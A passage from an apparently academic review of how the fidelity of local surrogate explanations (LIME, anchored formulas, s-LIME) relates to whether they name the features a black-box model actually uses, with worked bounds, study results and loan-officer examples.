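The first step fails without anchoring. The surrogate's output on the matching neighbours then differs from f(x), so a low fidelity error no longer implies that the model's outputs on those neighbours are close to f(x).

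When k = 5 and σ = 1, at least 0.731⁵, or 21%, of the neighbours match, so the relevance error is at most 1/0.209 = 4.79 times the fidelity error. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting who has a high income, the anchored surrogates had an average fidelity error of 0.152, which gives a bound of 4.79 × 0.152, or about 0.73. Koriche and colleagues measured a relevance error of only 0.094.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, where all of the surrogate's error falls on the matching fifth of the neighbourhood. On Adult, if a fifth of the neighbours matched, they accounted for only about 0.02 of the 0.152. The proof also works in only one direction. A surrogate can be very accurate on the matching inputs and still have a large fidelity error because it does badly elsewhere, so a low fidelity score doesn't show that the stated reasons are insufficient.

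A guarantee that the model decides at most 73% of matching people differently is of very little use. On the eight yes-or-no datasets in the experiments, the bound is between 0.51 and 1.09, and a bound above 1 rules out nothing. The reassuring figures on these datasets were measured in the experiments, and the theorem did not guarantee them.

At high fidelity the bound becomes useful. Suppose the officer's 0.95 is an R squared, computed on approve-or-refuse labels over a neighbourhood with σ = 1, for an anchored surrogate with five coefficients. The variance of labels coded +1 and −1 is at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most 0.05 and the fidelity error at most 0.0125. The model then decides at most 6% of matching applicants differently, a guarantee the officer could explain to an applicant. But five-term formulas don't often reach an R squared of 0.95 when approximating a neural network's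 yes-or-no decisions. By the same arithmetic, the surrogates for Adult had an average R squared of no more than 0.39, and no yes-or-no dataset in the study could have averaged above about 0.58.

The factor also depends heavily on k and σ. The third column below uses an input with 44 entries, the median in the study.

| σ | Chance that an entry flips | Entries changed, out of 44 | Factor, k = 2 | Factor, k = 5 | Factor, k = 8 |
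|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| 1 | 27% | 12 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A bank can tighten the bound by raising σ, but the explanation then describes fewer people. At σ = 3, a typical neighbour differs from the applicant in two entries, and moving to another income quartile changes two entries by itself.

### Why not measure relevance directly?

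Relevance error may be what the user cares about, but it is hard to minimise directly. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which means that it combines a search over feature lists with a count over exponentially many inputs. Estimating the count by sampling doesn't make the search easy, because a tiny change to a coefficient can alter which inputs match. The relevance error then jumps, which leaves an optimiser no gradient to follow. Fidelity error changes smoothly, so it is much easier to minimise.

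With k = 5 and σ = 1, about 1,000 or more of 5,000 sampled neighbours will match, and anyone who can query the model can count how many of those matches receive a different decision. An officer with query access who wants to check a finished explanation would do better to ask for that count than to derive a limit from the fidelity score. The bound matters most to people who design the software, because it justifies minimising fidelity error in the hope of a low relevance error.

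### Anchored explanations against LIME

Koriche and colleagues tested this on their neural networks for 16 datasets, eight with yes-or-no outcomes and eight with numerical ones. They used ten random test inputs from each dataset, for a total of 160 explanation tasks. Every method received the same 5,000 neighbours, with k = 5 and σ = 1.

They computed anchored explanations in two ways. An exact solver searched the possible feature combinations for up to two minutes per task, and on inputs with up to 69 entries it always proved that it had found the best anchored formula. A faster method, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error and then moves to the nearest anchored formula with at most five terms. It averaged under 0.15 seconds on every dataset and matched the solver's fidelity error to three decimal places on 12 of the 16. They also ran LIME and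 MAPLE, an older method that uses a random forest to decide which samples count as neighbours. MAPLE usually returned far more than five coefficients, so LIME is the fairer comparison.

LIME missed the anchor in all 160 tasks, which was almost inevitable because any deviation counts as a miss. The size of the miss matters more. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged between 0.026 and 0.783 depending on the dataset. In 7 of the 80 yes-or-no tasks it exceeded 1, which normally means the surrogate put the explained input in the wrong class.

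LIME's misses were probably larger in this study because the yes-or-no networks gave it only their final labels, without probabilities. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports a separate test that used probabilities from a random forest trained on Adult. Over 250 people, LIME's output at the target was off by an average of 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell to 0.043 when the neighbours came from real records similar to the target. An error of four percentage points would seldom mislead a loan officer, so LIME's lack of an anchor can be a minor or a serious defect, depending on the model and the sampling.

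Here are the average errors on six of the 16 datasets, measured on fresh samples, with the exact solver's results for the anchored explanations.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Postoperative | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
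| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets. Where the solver has proved its answer optimal, no anchored five-term formula with coefficients between −1 and 1 can have a lower error. LIME's coefficients stayed within that range, so in those cases it can only have achieved a lower error by missing the anchor. Its advantage also grew with the size of the miss, with a correlation of 0.92.

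The order reverses on relevance. LIME did worse than the exact solver on 15 datasets and tied on the other, where every method was nearly perfect. Its relevance error was 1.3 times the solver's at the median and about six times on Credit Approval. A bank that chose between these explanations by fidelity score would usually pick the one whose stated reasons had more exceptions.

The cancer data also show that the bound can fail for an unanchored surrogate. LIME's relevance error there was 5.22 times its fidelity error, above the bound's limit of 4.79. For anchored explanations the ratio never exceeded 1.95, and on the yes-or-no datasets it stayed below 1.

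Koriche and colleagues then varied the settings on four of the datasets. As the budget rose from one to eight coefficients, the anchored explanations' relevance error fell steadily, although the bound's factor grows with k. More concentrated neighbourhoods also reduced the error on three datasets, by a factor of about three on Adult, but not on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset on which the network mispredicted about 40% of cases. LIME had a higher relevance error throughout. Even with 100,000 neighbours, its error on all four datasets was higher than that of the anchored methods with 100.

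### What anchoring contributes

Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's higher relevance error to the missing anchor. This explanation is incomplete, because relevance error doesn't depend on the surrogate's output at the target. Adding a constant to all of LIME's outputs would anchor it, but the same inputs would still match, so its relevance error wouldn't change. The difference must come from the features LIME selects and the way their coefficients can cancel.

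The example of the bank with three conditions suggests how anchoring affects which features are selected. The contributions in an anchored formula must add up to the model's output for the applicant, so the fit favours features that push towards the decision. LIME can just as readily list a feature that pushed against the decision, such as an approved applicant's short credit history. Holding that feature fixed makes refusals more common among the matching applicants, which raises the relevance error.

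If that is right, part of LIME's deficit reflects a difference in purpose. An approved applicant may well want to know that a short history nearly led to a rejection, but relevance error penalises an explanation for including it. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because LIME also searches for features differently. Running the exact solver without the anchor would separate the two effects.

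### How far the conditions reach

The theorem is sound, and the ranking on relevance is too consistent to be an accident. The results on individual datasets are less certain. With ten inputs per dataset, the standard deviation is often larger than the average. On Credit Approval, the solver's relevance error was 0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and LIME's was 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.047. LIME also ran at its default settings, which were not tuned to these neighbourhoods. And the anchored methods were built to keep relevance error low, although they do so only indirectly, by minimising fidelity error.

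Flipping the entries independently is a more serious limitation. The encoding gives each numerical column four entries, one per quartile, and a real applicant has exactly one of them on. Independent flips at σ = 1 leave about 60% of such columns with no quartile or with several, so the 2% in a relevance error of 0.02 is measured on mostly impossible applicants. The proof relies on independence because its third step multiplies the probabilities. For a population of real applicants, the first two steps still hold, and one could estimate P by counting how many applicants match. If very few do, the factor becomes very large. The budget also counts entries rather than columns, so two quartiles of the same debt ratio use two of the five places.

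An uninformative explanation can also have a low relevance error. If the model approves 98% of neighbours, a list of features that it ignores entirely will have a relevance error of about 0.02 for an approved applicant. An explanation is informative only if its relevance error is substantially lower than the share of all neighbours who get a different decision from the target, so the officer should compare the two figures.

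The formal guarantee on the search for explanations requires far more samples than people use in practice. For five coefficients and 100 entries, it requires roughly 2.9 million samples to keep the fidelity error on the fitting samples within 0.1 of the true error, and multiplying by the factor of 4.79 then widens that margin to almost 0.5. The scores on fresh samples showed that 5,000 samples are enough in practice.

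### Guaranteeing fidelity throughout a region

Fidelity error and relevance error are both averages, so they can be low even when the surrogate is badly wrong on a few inputs. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) instead look for the largest box around the target in which the surrogate's fidelity stays above a threshold at every point. They define fidelity as 1 minus the absolute difference between the surrogate's output and the black box's. The box extends equally far in both directions on every feature.

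Their software starts with a small box and queries the black box at points inside it. If every point passes, it tries a larger box, often twice the width. If one fails, it tries a width halfway between that box and the last one that passed. After a fixed number of rounds, it reports the largest box in which no queried point failed. A user then knows where the explanation applies and where to ask for a new one. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, reusing LIME explanations inside such boxes took less than 20% of the queries needed to explain every applicant separately.

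The guarantee is probabilistic. If a share q of the box has fidelity close to the worst value, then Q uniformly random queries miss all of it with probability at most e^(−Qq). If the surrogate fails on 1% of the box, the chance that a thousand queries miss every failure is below 1 in 20,000. If it fails on only 0.01%, that chance rises to about 90%. To improve the odds, Dhurandhar and colleagues also developed a search that concentrates its queries around the worst points found so far. On an artificial ten-feature function where the correct half-width was 0.1, the search found 0.142 with ten queries per box and 0.1 with 10,000.

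A known bound on how fast the model's output can change gives a stronger guarantee. If the output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and the surrogate is linear and anchored, then the error stays within a chosen limit at every distance up to that limit divided by (‖α‖ + l), where ‖α‖ is the overall size of the surrogate's coefficients. This guarantee requires no queries and leaves no chance of an undetected failure. But a loan officer who can only query the model cannot establish l, and a model with hard cutoffs, such as a decision tree, has no finite l.

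## The case that matching outputs does not reveal the model's reasoning

A surrogate can stay within its error limit at every point of a region and still rely on features that the model does not use. Critics of fidelity consider this a practical danger because loan files and criminal records contain many correlated features.

### Why Rudin distrusts fitted explanations

Rudin (2018) wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than its model must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs. In Rudin's example, an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is wrong the other 10%. Users who can't tell when it is wrong have no grounds to trust either the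 explanation or the black box.

This argument works best against a surrogate for the whole model. A local surrogate can match the black box exactly in a small region without matching it anywhere else. The 90% figure also reflects how often the outputs differ, which is not the same as how often the surrogate's reasons are wrong.

A more important problem, according to Rudin, is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate that predicts arrest based on whether a person is black could mimic such a model fairly well. It would then mislead the judge and the defendant about how the model made its predictions.

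Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear model misses part of the effect of age, and some of that part can show up as an effect of race. Rudin argues only that ProPublica's model could not show that COMPAS depends on race, and doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores it.

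Rudin would prefer courts to use models that people can read. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### The reply that every useful summary omits something

Comparing surrogates with idealised scientific models also offers a reply to Rudin. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, and engineers still use it to predict pressure. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* makes a similar point against what it calls the "rationalization objection", that surrogates merely rationalise because they work quite differently from the systems they describe. Scientific idealisations also misrepresent their targets, so working differently is not enough to disqualify a surrogate. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) likewise notes that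 science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to distinguish idealisation from deception.

The reply shows that an inaccurate explanation can still be trustworthy, but it is a much weaker defence of an explanation that names the wrong feature. Engineers know what the gas law leaves out, and at ordinary pressures the omission hardly affects the answer. A defendant who reads that a score depends on their criminal record, when it actually depends on their race, doesn't know that one has been substituted for the other and would want to know.

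A substitution may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's next decision about a similar person, but it could badly mislead someone who is checking for discrimination or advising an applicant on what to change.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can replace the feature a black box uses with a different one without losing any fidelity. Their example has two features: x₁, which follows a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂, which always equals x₁. The black box outputs yes when x₂ is at least 0, while the explanation says it does so when x₁ is at least 0. Because the features are equal, the two rules agree on every input that the data can contain, and fidelity is 100%. But the explanation is based on x₁, which the black box never uses. In their set-up, x₂ is a feature that users would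 object to, such as race, and x₁ is one that they expect to see.

Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity over the whole data distribution, so the theorem is about explanations of a model in general, not about perturbations of one target.

Real features are seldom identical, but a further theorem covers features that are only correlated. Suppose the best explanation of a bank's model disagrees with the model on 2% of applicants, and an imitation of the model built without the objectionable features disagrees with it on 1%. The best explanation then disagrees with the imitation on at most 3%. If leaving the objectionable features out of explanations of the imitation adds 1 percentage point of disagreement, some explanation without them disagrees with the imitation on at most 4% of applicants, and with the bank's model on at most 5%. The bank could then report 95% fidelity for an explanation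 that conceals its model's use of the objectionable features.

To show that this can happen with real data, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a bail classifier that relied on race and gender. An explanation that mentioned both features matched 98.9% of the classifier's predictions for held-out defendants. Two explanations that mentioned neither matched 98.2% and 97.3%. Few people would accept an explanation that matched 98.9% but reject one that matched 98.2%. Most of the law students who saw one of these two explanations said they would trust the classifier.

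### The same example around a single target

The theorem does not cover the local samples that LIME and similar tools use. The following calculation is not in Lakkaraju and Bastani's paper, but it uses only their two rules and a normal distribution table.

Suppose the target is at (0, 0) and we make neighbours by adding independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature. The two rules then agree only when both features fall on the same side of zero, which happens 50% of the time. That fidelity is no better than a coin toss, so the error is visible in the score.

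If the target is instead at (2, 2), each feature is above zero with probability 0.977. Both rules output yes for 0.977², or 95.5%, of the neighbours, and both output no for about 0.05%. They therefore agree on about 95.6% of neighbours, even though the explanation still identifies the wrong feature. A rule that always outputs yes would agree with the model on 97.7% of neighbours.

| Target | Agreement of the wrong-feature rule | Agreement of "always yes" | "No" answers from the black box in 5,000 neighbours |
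|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2,500 |
| (1, 1) | 73.3% | 84.1% | 793 |
| (2, 2) | 95.6% | 97.7% | 114 |
| (3, 3) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 7 |

The wrong-feature rule never scores higher than the constant answer. Anyone who compared the two scores would become suspicious, but a loan officer who saw only "95.6%" would have no such warning.

LIME would not necessarily choose x₁ here. With independent noise, the black box's answers depend on x₂ alone, and a regression on 5,000 neighbours will give x₂ most of the weight if enough of the answers are "no". About 114 are "no" at (2, 2), and about seven at (3, 3). If the noise at (2, 2) is halved, most batches of 5,000 neighbours will contain only "yes" answers, which give the regression no information about either feature. Narrower neighbourhoods usually raise fidelity, but they can also remove the only evidence of which feature the model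 uses.

### The dilemma of correlated features

Independent noise exposed the error at (0, 0) because it produced inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in the data. A sampler that produced only realistic neighbours would keep the features equal, and the wrong explanation would score 100% at every target.

Suppose a bank's files record both how long applicants have lived at their current address and how long ago they last moved. Realistic samples cannot show which column the model uses, because the two always agree. Perturbing the columns independently can, but only by creating impossible applicants, such as someone who moved two years ago and has lived at the same address for nine. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, the model's outputs for such applicants would be informative, because the black box follows one simple rule everywhere. A neural network's outputs for them are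 much harder to interpret, because it was never trained on any. It might respond strongly to the address column only when the two columns disagree, and an explanation that named that column would then be accurate only for applicants who can't exist.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, treats locality as "a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby counterfactuals". Someone has to decide which hypothetical applicants matter, and a fidelity score that depends on that decision cannot justify it.

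*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports that, for 250 people in the Adult census data, changing the sampling method changed the coefficients of local surrogates without a comparable change in the surrogates' error on held-out samples. (Some of the sampling methods also produced many physically impossible people.) When explanations with different coefficients fit about equally well, fidelity gives little reason to prefer one of them.

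The dilemma is less severe when the correlation is weaker. If two normally distributed features centred on zero have a correlation of 0.99, rules that test the sign of each will agree on 95.5% of realistic inputs. At 0.95 they agree on 90%, so a tenth of realistic samples help to distinguish them. A surrogate that can use both features would then usually find the right one. It is more likely to go wrong if a limit on its length excludes the right feature, or if it is linear and cannot fit that feature's effect, as may have happened with COMPAS.

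### Reading the right answer off a simple model

The theorem shows that explanations with high fidelity can be wrong, but not how often they are. To find out, researchers need models whose reasoning they already know. They usually use additive models, in which each feature contributes a separate term to the total.

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) studied three kinds of linear additive model in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* In a linear regression, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. In a logistic regression, the log odds are additive but the probabilities are not, so the same product gives the feature's contribution to the log odds. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so a feature's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the applicant's value in one class and its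 probability in the other.

They compared these contributions with explanations from LIME and SHAP on 40 tabular datasets, and had the tools explain the log odds where necessary. Both tools passed on linear regression but often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), gives rank correlations for 20 classification datasets. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists order the features identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. LIME averaged 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.55 for naive Bayes. On a loan dataset it scored 0.40 and 0.31, and for naive Bayes on a spam dataset the correlation was negative.

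These results look damning because anyone can read the models in question, but the data probably account for some of the difference between logistic regression and the linear regressions that LIME explained well. LIME's average for logistic regression was about 0.75 on the six classification datasets without categorical columns and about 0.39 on the other 14. The shape of the function cannot account for the difference, since the log odds of a logistic regression are also a linear formula.

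For logistic regression, the "true" contributions also depend on where zero is set for each column. When Rahnama and colleagues rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1, instead of centring it on its mean, LIME's average for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, while for naive Bayes it rose from 0.55 to 0.64. They do not explain why only one type of model did worse. The reason is probably that logistic regression's contributions are coefficients multiplied by values, which change when zero moves, while the naive Bayes contributions do not. If the average debt ratio is 30%, a ratio of 40% counts as 10 points when measured from the average and as 40 points when measured from zero. Rescaling can therefore reorder logistic regression's true contributions while its predictions stay practically the same. Some of LIME's apparent errors may thus come from a different choice of zero.

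More recent work on neural networks may have the same weakness. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues tested explanations of a search-ranking model that runs each of 100 features through its own small network and adds up the outputs. They treated each small network's output as its feature's true contribution. For documents that the model ranked second, with 5,000 samples, the standard LIME package scored 1.94 and SHAP scored 1.96 on a measure of overlap with these true contributions, while random importance scores reached 1.93. Variants of LIME that did not sort values into quartiles did better, scoring up to 2.46.

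But adding 5 to one small network's output and subtracting 5 from another's would change the "true" contributions without changing any document's score. An explainer that can only query the model cannot detect such constants, so they may partly explain its poor result.

### Does accurate prediction go with correct attribution?

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, handled the starting point more carefully by adjusting for the different ways explainers define a contribution. When a model combined two features in a single term, they compared that term with the sum of the explainer's contributions for both. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions have the same proportions. On four real datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.049. LIME's ranged from 0.062 for a neural network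 on COMPAS data to 0.949 for an additive spline model on home-equity credit data. On 2,000 artificial models, all the explainers got worse as the features interacted more.

An additive explanation's contributions should sum to roughly the model's output, so the sum serves as the explanation's prediction. For each of seven combinations of dataset and model, Carmichael and Scheirer also correlated the accuracy of these predictions with the correctness of the contributions. Four of the rank correlations were 0.8 or higher, and the other three were 0.41, 0.35 and 0.20. They conclude that an explainer that predicts accurately does not necessarily produce faithful explanations.

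That is right, but every correlation was positive, which gives defenders of fidelity some support. The evidence is weak either way, because each correlation seems to compare the averages of only four or five explainers, and the predictions are for the explained inputs themselves, not for a neighbourhood around them. Even if the loan officer knew that SHAP beats LIME on both counts, she would not know whether a LIME explanation that scores 0.95 is more likely to be right than one that scores 0.70.

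*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement on outputs with agreement on reasons across many more pairs of models, to examine how well an open language model can stand in for a closed one. The researchers gave 11 models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. Between pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Every pair agreed less on the effects than on the answers.

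Some of the agreement on answers arose because both models often knew the right one. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was "false". The two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters had the highest agreement on both answers (0.96) and effects (0.83). High agreement on outputs therefore seems to be real but incomplete evidence of agreement on reasons. A language model is also a far more complex surrogate than LIME's short formula, so these figures don't apply to LIME.

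### What the explanation claims

Even someone who can read the whole model may have to choose between several correct explanations of a decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has either high debt or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. Either one is enough for a refusal, so it is unclear whether "high debt" alone is a faithful explanation.

One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the stated reasons and checks whether the decision stays the same, which it does for high debt. Another, comprehensiveness, removes the stated reasons and checks whether the decision changes. High debt fails this test because the short history alone is enough for a refusal. A third, infidelity, compares the changes in output that an explanation predicts with the changes that occur. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026)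 shows that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

In their view, the tests disagree because requiring faithfulness in general leaves important choices open, such as what an explanation is meant to show about the model and which altered inputs are relevant to that claim. The setting in which an explanation is used can justify some of these choices. US law, for example, requires creditors who turn down an application to state their principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one US bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved. The applicant with high debt and a short history would need to hear about both, since paying off the debt would not be enough to get the loan.

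This weakens the critics' case slightly, because some explanations that fail one test of faithfulness correctly answer a different question. But an explanation that names x₁ when the model uses only x₂ is still wrong. Changing x₁ alone doesn't change the model's answer, so x₁ is not a reason for that answer in any of these senses.

### Matching a network without its advantage

A surrogate can also name sensible features and still miss what makes a complex model worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) introduces a linearity score, which is the R squared between a neural network's outputs and those of the linear formula that best imitates it, computed over the whole dataset instead of the neighbourhood of one target. A score near 1 means that the network behaves almost like a linear formula. On an artificial task where the answer was x · sin(x) plus noise, the network learned the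 curve well and its linearity score was about zero, as it should have been.

On medical insurance costs, the surrogate that Eshbaugh trained to copy the network matched it closely, with a linearity score of 0.92. But the surrogate predicted the real costs less well than an ordinary linear model trained directly on them, with an R squared of 0.67 against 0.78. The network reached 0.87.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a linear surrogate cannot predict the real costs better than the best linear fit to them on the same data. It must therefore lose whatever the network gained from being nonlinear. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact best fits on the same data, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R squared from 0.87 to about 0.98. A properly trained network should not leave so much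 room for improvement. The surrogate was probably not quite the best available fit, or the scores came from different subsets of the data.

In Eshbaugh's California housing results, the surrogate matched the network about equally well in two income ranges, but it was less accurate than the network in one and more accurate in the other. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the extremes as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in the middle and in the top tenth. In the middle, the surrogate's typical error was 0.72 and the network's was 0.52. In the top tenth, the surrogate's was 0.84 and the network's was 0.93.

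None of this tests whether a surrogate names the right features. That question matters to a loan officer who wants to know why the bank's model refused an applicant a simple scorecard would have approved. The reason could lie in the small part of the model's behaviour that the surrogate leaves out.

### The experiment that would settle the dispute

Defenders and critics mostly disagree about what share of wrong explanations have high fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a wrong explanation can have high fidelity, but none of the tests on readable models measured the share that do.

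A direct test would use many models in which researchers can directly read each feature's contribution, with features that range from independent to almost identical. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a correct attribution and which baseline to measure contributions from. They would then generate thousands of explanations with one tool, score each for local fidelity on fresh samples from a stated distribution, and count how many incorrect explanations score above 0.9.

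*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a similar design for language models. It edits a model so that the basis of its answers is known, pairs a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one, and counts how often a metric scores the faithful one higher. If local fidelity picked the right explanation in nine out of ten pairs for simple additive models, even with strongly correlated features, its defenders would be largely right about those models. If it picked the right one in only about half, a high score would be no evidence of the model's reasons. Success on simple additive models might not extend to deep networks, but there would be little reason to trust a method on deep networks if it failed on the simple ones.

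## How the choice of neighbours changes the score and the explanation

Anyone who measures fidelity on neighbouring samples must first define a neighbour by choosing where to centre the samples, how widely to spread them, how much weight to give distant ones, whether to let features vary independently, and whether to use real or artificial records. Researchers have varied all of these settings while keeping the model and the target the same. The explanation often changed, sometimes with hardly any change in the fidelity score.

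### Where to centre the samples

For tabular data, the lime package centres its samples on the training data by default and relies on weights to make the fit local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed how this can go wrong. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking half-moons of artificial data, then used LIME to explain its output at three points near parts of the forest's boundary that run in different directions. LIME's linear boundaries had similar slopes at all three points, and at one the slope had the wrong sign. The surrogates had captured the overall shape of the data but missed its local shape. Similarly, a feature that matters for nearly all of a bank's applicants could hide one that matters only for people like this applicant.

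The fidelity score showed the problem only when the test points were close to the target. Laugel and colleagues drew test points evenly from a ball around each target and measured how reliably the surrogate ranked points of one class above points of the other. LIME scored clearly worse in small balls than in large ones.

Their own method centres the samples on the decision boundary instead. It searches in growing spheres around the target until it finds an input that receives a different decision, then samples evenly around that input. This raised the average score in small balls from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset and from 0.86 to 0.96 on a cancer dataset. Narrowing LIME's weights gave only 0.70 and 0.87, so reweighting did little to make up for poorly placed samples.

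The new centre also changes what the explanation describes. The nearest approved profile is similar to that of an applicant who narrowly misses approval, but it may be very different from that of an applicant who is far from approval. In the second case, the surrogate describes how the model treats people similar to the approved profile. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that a single boundary point may not be enough, since the boundary can surround the target on several sides. Models that output a number, such as an interest rate, have no decision boundary to search for.

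### When the neighbourhood is too narrow

Narrowing the neighbourhood can make LIME fail, even if complex models are simple close up. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found this in *S-LIME* when they explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset. With the kernel width at 0.1, every coefficient was zero. At 0.75 and 100 the coefficients were not zero, but the two widths gave different rankings of the features.

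The breakdown happens because LIME draws its samples first and weights them afterwards. When the width shrinks, the samples stay where they are and their weights fall towards zero. At a width of 0.1, LIME's formula gives a neighbour at distance 1 a weight of e^(−100), which is effectively zero. Almost all the weight is then on the target itself, and a regression cannot estimate a slope from one point.

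Gaudel and colleagues' method, s-LIME, gives all neighbours equal weight and samples them closer to the target as the width shrinks. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise of that width to the target's values. For images, it fades patches partly towards black instead of switching them off. As the width approaches zero, the coefficients of a formula that uses every feature approach the black box's slopes at the target.

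For a random forest, those slopes are zero almost everywhere, because the output doesn't change until a feature crosses a threshold. A sufficiently narrow s-LIME explanation of a forest therefore has only zero coefficients. This surrogate matches the model with a mean squared error of zero but gives the applicant no reasons. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based surrogate for such models.

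The best width can also differ from one input to the next. For a deep network that classifies the changing brightness of stars, R squared peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three inputs. For a simple logistic regression on the same data, the same widths worked for all three. If a bank has a complex model and uses one width for every applicant, it will probably explain some of its decisions at the wrong scale.

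*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) avoids a fixed width for this reason. It divides each feature's range into stretches over which the model's predictions follow a roughly straight line, then fits the surrogate to the real records that share the target's stretch on every feature. The procedure uses no random perturbations, so repeating it gives the same explanation. With many features, though, few records may share the target's stretch on all of them.

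### Does a higher R squared lead to the right features?

Gaudel and colleagues also found some of the best evidence in favour of fidelity. On the star data, they used models whose important segments they could identify, and checked how many of those segments the explanation picked out at each width. It picked out the most at the width where R squared was highest. They conclude that practitioners can use R squared to choose the width when they don't know which features the model uses.

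The results for tabular data support the same conclusion, with exceptions. For each method, they are based on the width that gave it the highest average R squared.

| Black box | Method | R squared | Share of the model's features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | LIME | 0.42 | 52% |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | s-LIME | 1.00 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, diabetes | LIME | 0.99 | 88% |
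| Logistic regression, diabetes | s-LIME | 1.00 | 100% |
| Decision tree, diabetes | s-LIME | 0.46 | 95% |

On COMPAS, better fidelity came with a much better list of features. But on the diabetes data, LIME had an R squared of 0.99 and still left out an eighth of the features that the model used, while an explanation of the decision tree with an R squared of only 0.46 recovered almost all of them. The evidence supports using R squared to compare widths for one method and one model, but not reading 0.99 as a guarantee or comparing scores between a smooth model and a tree. A linear surrogate also fits logistic regression easily, because logistic regression is nearly linear over a small region.

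### How a feature can disappear from the explanation

Changing the kernel width can also remove a single feature from an explanation while the rest remain. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a black box that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores its other eight features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ one of about −4.1, although the model relies on them equally. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ fell to zero, so a user would have concluded that the model ignored x₂.

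This happens because LIME divides features into quartiles. The surrogate's input records only whether a neighbour's x₂ falls in the same quartile as the target's, so the coefficient reflects the difference between the average output inside and outside that quartile. Garreau and von Luxburg weighted neighbours by their actual distance from the target. Changing the width therefore moves the centre of the weighted sample, which lies between the target and the average of the data. At one width, the centre falls in the middle of the target's quartile. The low values of x₂ outside the quartile then balance the high ones, so the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero.

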